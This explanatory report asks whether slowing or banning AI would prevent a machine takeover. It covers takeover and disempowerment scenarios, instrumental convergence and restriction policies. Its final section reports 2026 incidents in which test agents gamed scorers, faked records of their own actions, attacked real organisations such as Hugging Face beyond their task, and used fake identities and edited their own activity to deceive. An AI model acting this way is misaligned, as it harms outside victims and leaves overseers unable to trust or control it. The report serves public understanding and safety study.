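# Would Opposing AI Development Prevent a Machine Takeover?

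## What are the Terminator scenario and the case for stopping AI?

In a Terminator-style scenario, artificial intelligence (AI) systems act against people on their own initiative, resist shutdown, and kill or permanently disempower humanity. The name comes from the film series that director James Cameron began in 1984. Researchers who study the danger use the term AI takeover for any case in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, with or without robots and war. Some people conclude that if such systems could destroy us, nobody should build them. They want governments or companies to slow, pause or ban the development of advanced AI, and this report calls all three policies restriction.

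The Terminator films dramatise this question. In them, the American military hands its strategic defences to a computer network, Skynet. When the network becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back. Most of humanity dies, and machines hunt the survivors.

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the heroes try to prevent the war by stopping the research. Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance, sets out to kill Miles Dyson, the engineer whose microprocessor will make Skynet possible, but she cannot do it. A Terminator that the resistance has reprogrammed then tells Dyson what his work will lead to, and he helps them blow up his laboratory. An opponent of AI could hardly hope for a better result, since the inventor agrees and the chip and most of the research are destroyed.

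In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the war still happens because a developer working for the US military has acquired the patents of Dyson's company and built Skynet. Skynet is now software running on thousands of computers, so there is no core to destroy. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores that sequel and lets the victory over Skynet stand, but a different AI, built for cyberwarfare, starts another war. The films illustrate two ways the strategy could fail, though they are not evidence about policy. Somebody else could build the same system, or somebody could build a different one that is just as dangerous.

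### How a machine could come to have the wrong aims

In the Terminator films, Skynet attacks after it becomes self-aware. The researchers' concern starts with how companies make AI and does not depend on a machine being conscious or angry.

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, consists largely of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights start out more or less random, and a training program, not an engineer, adjusts them. In the first stage, called pretraining, the program gives the model a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would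 have reduced it. It repeats this step over vast quantities of data. The second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks, often by reinforcing the answers and actions that score well. Recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The total calculation that goes into a model is its training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which is why many plans for restriction begin with the chips.

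Engineers grow an AI system from data instead of coding it line by line, as Miotti (2026) puts it in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. They can test what the system does, but they cannot reliably read its aims from the weights or write in different ones by hand.

This matters because training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and different aims can produce the same score. Suppose a training program rewards a model each time its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. Scher and colleagues report that current models do exploit unintended solutions of this kind, and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the intended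 aims.

A misaligned chatbot may be no more than a nuisance. A takeover requires a further step, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over one's surroundings, so a capable system would tend to seek control as a subgoal, whatever its final goal was. It would also tend to resist shutdown, as Skynet does in the Terminator films, because a system that is off achieves nothing. Silk (2023), in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, quotes Hinton's argument and finds it hopelessly vague because it doesn't explain how one would get from ChatGPT to Skynet. That was a fair criticism of public warnings in 2023, and any serious case for restriction has to answer it with evidence.

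The other part of the worry is speed. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) recounts a computing pioneer's 1966 prediction that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Each version of a model builds a faster and more capable one, with people doing less of the work each time.

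AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems. By September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" meant that it could do most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*

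It is less clear whether runaway improvement would follow. The share of code that a model writes measures volume, and Anthropic cautions that its figures probably overstate productivity gains. Some of the work is also hard to automate, such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised papers, and the slowest task can delay the rest. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that models have helped to build their successors for years. However, Semafor cites a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, of whom 23 thought that such an explosion could follow once AI does the research, and 20 considered the risk severe and urgent.

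The loop strengthens the case for stopping AI even if it falls well short of an explosion. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix misalignment in one generation before the next arrives, and a government that waits for an unmistakable warning may have only months to act. But an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. OpenAI gives this as a reason to build one, while admitting that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

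### Four things called opposing AI

People who "oppose AI" want quite different things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the next.

The mildest position is to slow AI development, and its best-known advocate is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei (2026) argues in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress should be slow enough for risk prevention to keep up. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed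 him and also said that progress would remain rapid, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

A conditional pause goes further, because work on more capable models stops for a time. Anthropic as a company has said that it would slow or temporarily pause its development if its global competitors verifiably did the same. As long as one serious rival declines, or cannot prove that it has stopped, the promise does not require Anthropic to do anything. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was bolder in that it named a length of time.

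Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the non-profit ControlAI, wants an international treaty that permanently bans superintelligence. He defines this as AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous, and able to overpower a country's national security institutions. Less capable AI would remain legal. Other advocates would let a ban end once certain conditions are met. The halt in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would last until superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly for decades, and the ban proposed in a 2025 public statement would last until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support. Because superintelligence does not yet exist, and nobody can safely build a system to test whether it is superintelligent, all these bans would in practice have to stop development at some earlier and less certain point.

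The last position is that all AI development should stop. Hardly anyone prominent holds it literally, since that would include spam filters and route planners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, comes closest. He expects that anyone who builds an AI much smarter than humans will kill everyone on Earth. Silk reports that in 2023 he called for a complete end to the development of powerful AI, under a treaty that states would enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary.

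Amodei and Miotti disagree mainly about a technical question, whether careful people can solve alignment in the time a slowdown would provide. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight, and adds that even if one company found one, nothing would stop another from rushing ahead without it. If he is right, an extra year or two of work would help little.

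### Five conditions, and who denies them

As a strategy against a machine takeover, restriction succeeds only if five things are true:

1. The danger is real.
2. Restriction reaches the systems that carry the danger.
3. Somebody can impose restriction and make it hold.
4. Restriction does not create a greater danger than the one it removes.
5. Restriction beats the alternatives at its price.

The strategy fails if any one of these conditions fails. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes are right about the danger and carry out their plan perfectly. They lose in the next film because the second condition fails. Their explosives reached only one company, and the danger did not depend on that company.

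In the autumn of 2026, opponents of a slowdown disputed different points on this list. President Donald Trump rejected the first, calling the fear that AI could destroy the world a "hoax", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Silk makes a more modest version of the objection, that hypothetical takeovers distract from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and predictive policing. Those harms are a reason to regulate present systems, but they are not evidence of how likely a takeover is. Silk also allows that society's slowness to adapt may justify slower development.

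George Kurtz, who heads the security firm CrowdStrike, thinks it is too late. "The genie's out of the bottle," he said, pointing to models already in circulation that are capable of dangerous behaviour. Some of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. His point is strong against a plan to undo what exists, but weaker against preventing something more capable, which is what most advocates of restriction propose.

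Others doubt that restriction could hold. The investor Gene Munster compared the proposed slowdown to easing off from 200 miles an hour to 195. He described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone stopped. A sharper version of this objection is that if one country holds back, its rival will take the lead, which would make matters worse. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation of AI but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves, since these could protect their commercial advantage.

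Those who rely on markets dispute the fifth condition. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls the choice between speed and safety a false choice, and says that companies should move as fast as they can and stop when a product seems out of control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that customers will prefer models they can trust, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm, as Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports. This is plausible for ordinary failures, which customers notice and courts can punish. But these incentives are weakest against a takeover, the greatest danger, because it would leave no customers to switch suppliers and no court to award damages.

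Nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake. Huang would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and a market leader such as Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, might be glad to see its rivals stop. These motives are worth knowing, but they largely cancel out and do not change the five conditions.

### When does an uncertain restriction lower the risk?

Nobody can be sure in advance that a restriction will hold. A little algebra shows how sure one needs to be. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe without restriction, *r* the risk if restriction holds, and *s* the risk if governments try restriction and it fails. Let *q* be the chance that it holds. The overall risk of trying is then

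*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

and trying is the safer course when this comes to less than *p*. Provided that *s* is larger than *r*, rearranging gives the break-even point:

*q* > (*s* − *p*) / (*s* − *r*)

If *p* = 10%, *r* = 4% and *s* = 12%, the threshold is (12 − 10) / (12 − 4), or 25%. Attempting a restriction that has a 50% chance of holding lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, while attempting one that has a 10% chance raises it to 11.2%. These numbers are invented only to show how the test works.

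The value of *r* is above zero because a pause ends some day and a restriction may miss some dangerous systems. The value of *s* may be above *p* because a failed attempt could leave the least careful developers in the lead. If a failed attempt raised the risk to 20% instead of 12%, the restriction would need a 62.5% chance of holding. If failure left the risk unchanged, so that *s* equalled *p*, any chance of success would be enough. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about restriction if only one of them expects a failed attempt to increase the risk.

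The test is crude because it allows only for restrictions that hold or fail completely, when a real one might hold for three years or in half the world. It also leaves out the harm done by delay, so a restriction can pass the test and still be a bad policy if it reduces risk only slightly and people go without large benefits. Amodei, while arguing for a slowdown, mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

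## Which AI catastrophes do risk researchers describe, and which could a halt prevent?

Restriction can prevent a catastrophe only if it reaches the systems that would cause it, so its effect depends on the type of catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause: malicious people, competition between companies or armies, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that pursue aims of their own, as in the Terminator films. In practice the causes combine, since competition may lead a company to release a misaligned system that it would otherwise have kept testing. It is therefore more useful to treat each catastrophe as a chain of events and ask which event a restriction would prevent.

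### Sudden takeover by a misaligned superintelligence

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares set out the starkest case, that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues, who start from this thesis, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The chain of events runs roughly like this:

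1. A company trains a system that plans, persuades and writes software far better than people do. Training also leaves the system with an aim that nobody intended.
2. The system can tell when the company is testing it. It behaves well in the tests, because the company would retrain or shut down a system that failed them.
3. The company deploys the system. People come to depend on it, supervise it less and give it more access.
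4. The system secures its position. It may copy itself to other data centres, steal money, or hire people to do physical work.
5. Once nobody can switch it off, it pursues its aim openly. People die because they might build a rival system, or because its projects consume what they need to live.

The middle of this chain follows a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which the company runs many safety tests and retrains the system until it passes them all. The company believes this has made the system helpful, but the system has only learned to pass tests. Researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops acting helpful.

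A takeover could also start with a reckless person. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes someone releasing a capable agent (an AI system that acts on its own) without safeguards. The agent spreads copies of itself, pays for them through cybercrime, and hacks robots so it can act in the physical world. In an early experiment of this kind, an agent called ChaosGPT was told to cause harm but achieved nothing. AI systems have since become better at hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring of systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they could power agents that carry out cyberattacks entirely on their own.

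The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists three conditions that must all be met before AI systems escape human control. The systems need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A cap on training is meant to reduce the capability, alignment research the propensity, and limits on use the opportunity. Some experts think no such catastrophe will happen, because AI will never become capable enough or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

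### Why would almost any goal lead to a struggle for control?

The takeover scenario depends on an argument called instrumental convergence, which Hinton made informally when he warned about AI seeking control as a subgoal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement in 2012. He argued that some things, such as staying in operation or having money, increase an agent's chance of reaching a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

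The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so even without a fear of death, it would favor plans in which it stays on. It would also favor plans that gain it computing power, information and allies, because these can help it complete the task. It would even have a reason to protect its goal from change, because it would fetch less coffee if someone reprogrammed it to make tea.

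A toy calculation shows the force of the argument. Suppose that a system which stays on can bring about any of *n* outcomes, including its own shutdown, while a system which accepts shutdown now gets only that one outcome. If we know nothing about its goals, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. The chance that it does better by staying on is then

1 − 1/*n*

This comes to 67% for three outcomes and 99% for a hundred. The more outcomes a system could bring about by staying on, the less likely it is to rank shutdown highest.

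Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops a much more general version. He represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome, and assumes that the agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected value. Roughly, something is a convergent goal if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds that power qualifies under several definitions, but that this is often little help in predicting what an agent will do. For example, if an agent must choose between money and information, which one gives it more power may depend on what it wants to do. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve nearly any goal, so the argument is stronger for a superintelligence than for a chatbot.

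The main objection is that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI would disempower humanity must therefore show both that AI systems would seek power and that nothing else they value would hold them back. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that resistance to shutdown is catastrophic only under further assumptions.

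Thorstad also doubts that training will produce goals as badly wrong as the argument requires. Training does sometimes go wrong. One very simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it in surroundings full of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. By contrast, when Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

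His bank example is a good reply to anyone who treats instrumental convergence as a proof. Companies do not choose an AI system's goals at random, and they try hard to train in the scruples he describes. GPT-4o's answer is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model can identify what people consider right. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, sociopaths can do this too and do not always act on it. Instrumental convergence remains a default tendency that training has to overcome. Judging how well training does so requires experiments and the record of incidents in 2026 rather than more philosophy.

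### What do the Terminator films get right and wrong?

The films are right about resistance to shutdown, which instrumental convergence explains. They are also right that the machine's position matters as much as its intelligence. In *Terminator 2*, the US military fits its stealth bombers with new computers. The bombers fly perfectly without crews, and Congress funds Skynet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that raise the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has for affecting the world, and what people have authorised it to do. Skynet rates as high as possible on all three, and people gave it that position because the computers had worked so well in the bombers.

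A dangerous AI system need not hate people, as the machines in films do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person who has nothing against ants but removes a colony from the front lawn to use the lawn for something else. The system need not be conscious either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception, planning and awareness of being tested by what a system does, without assuming that it experiences anything. A takeover also doesn't require humanoid robots, since a system with money can pay people to do physical work and guard its hardware.

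The films are most misleading about the war, in which human soldiers fight the machines for decades and destroy Skynet's defences in 2029. A system that planned better than its opponents would have little reason to start a fight it might lose, and a nuclear war would wreck the power stations and chip factories it needed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, which would leave no one to form a resistance.

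These errors can distort policy. Someone who expects robot soldiers may want to ban robots, although the dangerous system could be software in an ordinary data centre. People who expect open hostility may wait for it before supporting restrictions, which are meant to take effect before a system becomes able to win.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without an attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did the work more cheaply, all these people would lose their leverage.

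In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies adopt AI because competitors do, and firms that insist on close human supervision fall behind. Wages shrink as a share of income, and human customers matter less. Governments then draw their revenue from AI profits instead of from citizens' work. The researchers compare this to states funded by oil, which can buy the loyalty of important groups and have less reason to listen to everyone else. AI also replaces human officials in policing and administration, who could refuse an order. Elections may continue, but voters can no longer change much. People may still be rich at this stage. At worst, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

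This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy people vote for can help them in one area and weaken them in another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their income but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

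Each part of this scenario is plausible, but the whole is uncertain because the same trend would have to continue for a long time against growing opposition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment would probably arrive while workers could still vote to interrupt that progress, perhaps through a halt.

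### Biological and cyber attacks

In misuse scenarios, a person uses an obedient AI system to cause harm. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world, released poison in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group could do far worse with a pathogen. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and access to create new pathogens. An AI assistant could give many more people the expertise they lack. An infection can spread around the world before an effective defence is ready.

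In 2022 researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. These were only designs on a computer, and an attacker would still have to make one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still protects us. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a more recent consensus among international experts that frontier models are reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

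A cyberattack takes fewer steps because the attacker needs no laboratory. An AI system could find a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, write code to exploit it, and repeat this against thousands of targets. Russian military hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in 2015 without help from AI. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

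### War through military AI

Armies have a reason to automate even if their generals distrust AI. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, so each side removes people from decisions to keep up. If both sides automate retaliation, a false alarm can set off real attacks before anyone can intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a flash war, after the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes before the market recovered.

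As a historical warning, they cite the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. He was right, and an automated system built to follow the protocol could have started a nuclear war.

In November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep a person in the loop for military decisions, but this helps only if that person is willing to overrule the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that concrete scenarios are still lacking for how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The argument that a flash war could happen therefore rests on analogy, although Petrov's case shows that false alarms do occur.

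Autonomous weapons are already in use. A drone operating without human oversight probably hunted retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

### Seizure of power by a small group

A coup has always needed many helpers, some of whom may refuse. AI could remove this obstacle. In a scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the head of an AI company and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to its newest system before anyone outside knows what it can do. They use it to pursue their own objectives and build up power, and eventually move against the elected government.

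*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on "secretly loyal" AI, which appears to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of a few people. Developers can derive a whole workforce of AI systems from a few originals, so corrupting those few could corrupt the whole workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how automated armies could come under the control of a foreign enemy that hacks them, people at the companies that build them, or a leader already in office.

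Progress on alignment does not remove the danger that someone will use AI to seize power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts the misuse of aligned AI as a separate catastrophic risk, since a would-be dictator could use a system that reliably does what its owner wants. A halt would delay such a system, although enforcing the halt would also give governments new powers. Scher and colleagues accept that drawback, arguing that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence.

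### Accidents from systems trusted too far

People stop checking an AI system that is right most of the time. If they then put it in charge of something important, an ordinary error can do enormous damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. People can also lose the skill to notice mistakes. A clinical study found that after several months of working with AI, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

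Developers make mistakes too. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while tidying their code, and overnight a model they were training to write uplifting text produced hateful and sexually explicit text instead. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake in a system running a chemical plant or a water supply could kill people, though probably not all of humanity. Such an accident is relevant to extinction mainly because it could start something larger, such as a war.

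### Which restriction reaches which catastrophe?

Proposals for restriction fall into three broad types. A cap on new frontier training forbids training more capable models but usually leaves existing ones in use. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat below the training compute of many recent models. It also limits research, because better algorithms could otherwise produce dangerous systems below the cap. A ban on superintelligence only, such as Miotti's, permits all less capable systems. Limits on use regulate what people may do with AI, but not its development. Hendrycks and colleagues would forbid companies to give AI systems open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, or control of critical infrastructure until research has shown that this is safe. They would also require a human to make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

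The table rates how well each type would work if people obeyed it.

| Scenario | Cap on new frontier training | Ban on superintelligence only | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Strong, if it comes before anyone trains a dangerous system | Strong, if the legal line is low enough | Weak against a system that can evade oversight |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partial: existing models go on replacing people | Weak: the process needs no superintelligence | Strong at first, but competition wears them down |
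| Biological or cyber attack | Partial: blocks more capable models, leaves released ones | Weak | Partial: work on company servers, fail for downloaded models |
| War through military AI | Weak against present weapons | Weak | Strong |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Partial: denies plotters a stronger system | Partial: rules out the most extreme case | Partial: bind outsiders better than insiders |
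| Accidents from misplaced trust | Weak for systems already in service | Weak | Strong |

A training cap suits the takeover scenario because the dangerous system does not yet exist. If making it requires a very large training run, preventing the run prevents the system, without anyone having to know what its aims would have been. Limits on use bind the people who deploy a system, but a system that can deceive its overseers and copy itself elsewhere may not stay where they put it. It could also escape from its developer's computers before any customer has used it.

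The cap would do much less against the misuse of released models. People could keep running open-weight models they have already downloaded, and monitoring might not catch them. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows groups of up to 16 high-end AI chips (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025) to go unmonitored, and it requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. These exemptions spare universities and small firms, but a terrorist group could use them to run a downloaded model or remove its safeguards. The cap would keep that group from getting a better model next year, so the danger would stay at roughly the level set by the best model already released.

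For a similar reason, the cap would not cover autonomous weapons already in service. The Libyan case suggests that a drone can hunt people without anything like a frontier model. Only rules about what armed forces may deploy, and which decisions they must leave to people, address these weapons directly. Better models might make future weapons more dangerous, and a cap would help prevent that.

A long halt would probably stop gradual disempowerment well before it was complete, because AI could not replace people in nearly every job without more capable models. But companies would keep finding new uses for the models they have. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection has to come later in the chain of events, in how society integrates AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues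 suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them gives up wealth that other countries will take.

A ban on superintelligence alone targets little besides the takeover scenario. In practice it may become a cap on training, because the book's draft treaty treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

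Scher and colleagues chose a tool best suited to preventing takeover because they think humanity could probably survive the other catastrophes, terrible as they would be, but could not recover from a takeover. If they are right, a halt can be worthwhile even though it leaves some lesser dangers unaddressed. But their cap works only if it takes effect before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. After that, governments would also have to control inference wherever copies of the model exist.

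## How strong is the evidence that AI could turn against people?

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI could turn against people came from theory and laboratory experiments. That year, AI models under test attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

These incidents bear on three claims, each stronger than the last. There is good evidence that models sometimes break rules to finish a task, thin and mixed evidence that they hold lasting aims of their own, and indirect evidence that such aims would lead to a takeover.

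### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In this test, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent was told to use only that flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that limit hacking by its public models. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

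Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stuck agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. The investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI.

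About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They began with login credentials they found exposed on the internet, then exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's systems and gained administrator-level control of several groups of servers.

The agents took a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's databases and messaging platform. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, although OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI didn't discover the agents until a security alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked them out.

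The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but a paper on ExploitGym had led them to conclude that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents whose reasoning the investigators classified, 97 gave this kind of reason for joining the attack. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

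These agents write out their reasoning before they act, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried to. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked records of their own actions, always as small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer.

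These findings about motive are less certain than the fact that the attack happened. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Real targets in supposed simulations

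Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a Claude model had to find a flag in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran that episode, the model usually kept going. An early version of Opus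 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later replayed parts of the PyPI incident with clearer evidence that the environment was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had been reckless about the consequences. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

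The reversal shows that a model's own account of its motives is weak evidence of what they are. Anthropic had relied on the models' written reasoning to judge what they believed, and now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

### The invented colleagues

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network and deliberately allowed them to use the internet, but did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

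In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI concluded that the model had acted to complete its task and that its deception was a by-product.

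In October, AISI examined the motives further in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged the risk of harm and attacked anyway. This is worse than the PyPI case, in which clear enough evidence stopped the model.

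### Did the tests cause the behaviour?

The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given its hacking agents an open internet connection and removed their safeguards. These conditions were unusual, and OpenAI later found that in the same test, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as its four.

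However, the test conditions cannot explain why models behaved so differently in the same situation. When Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The open connection made the attack possible, but whether a model attempted it depended on how its developers had trained it.

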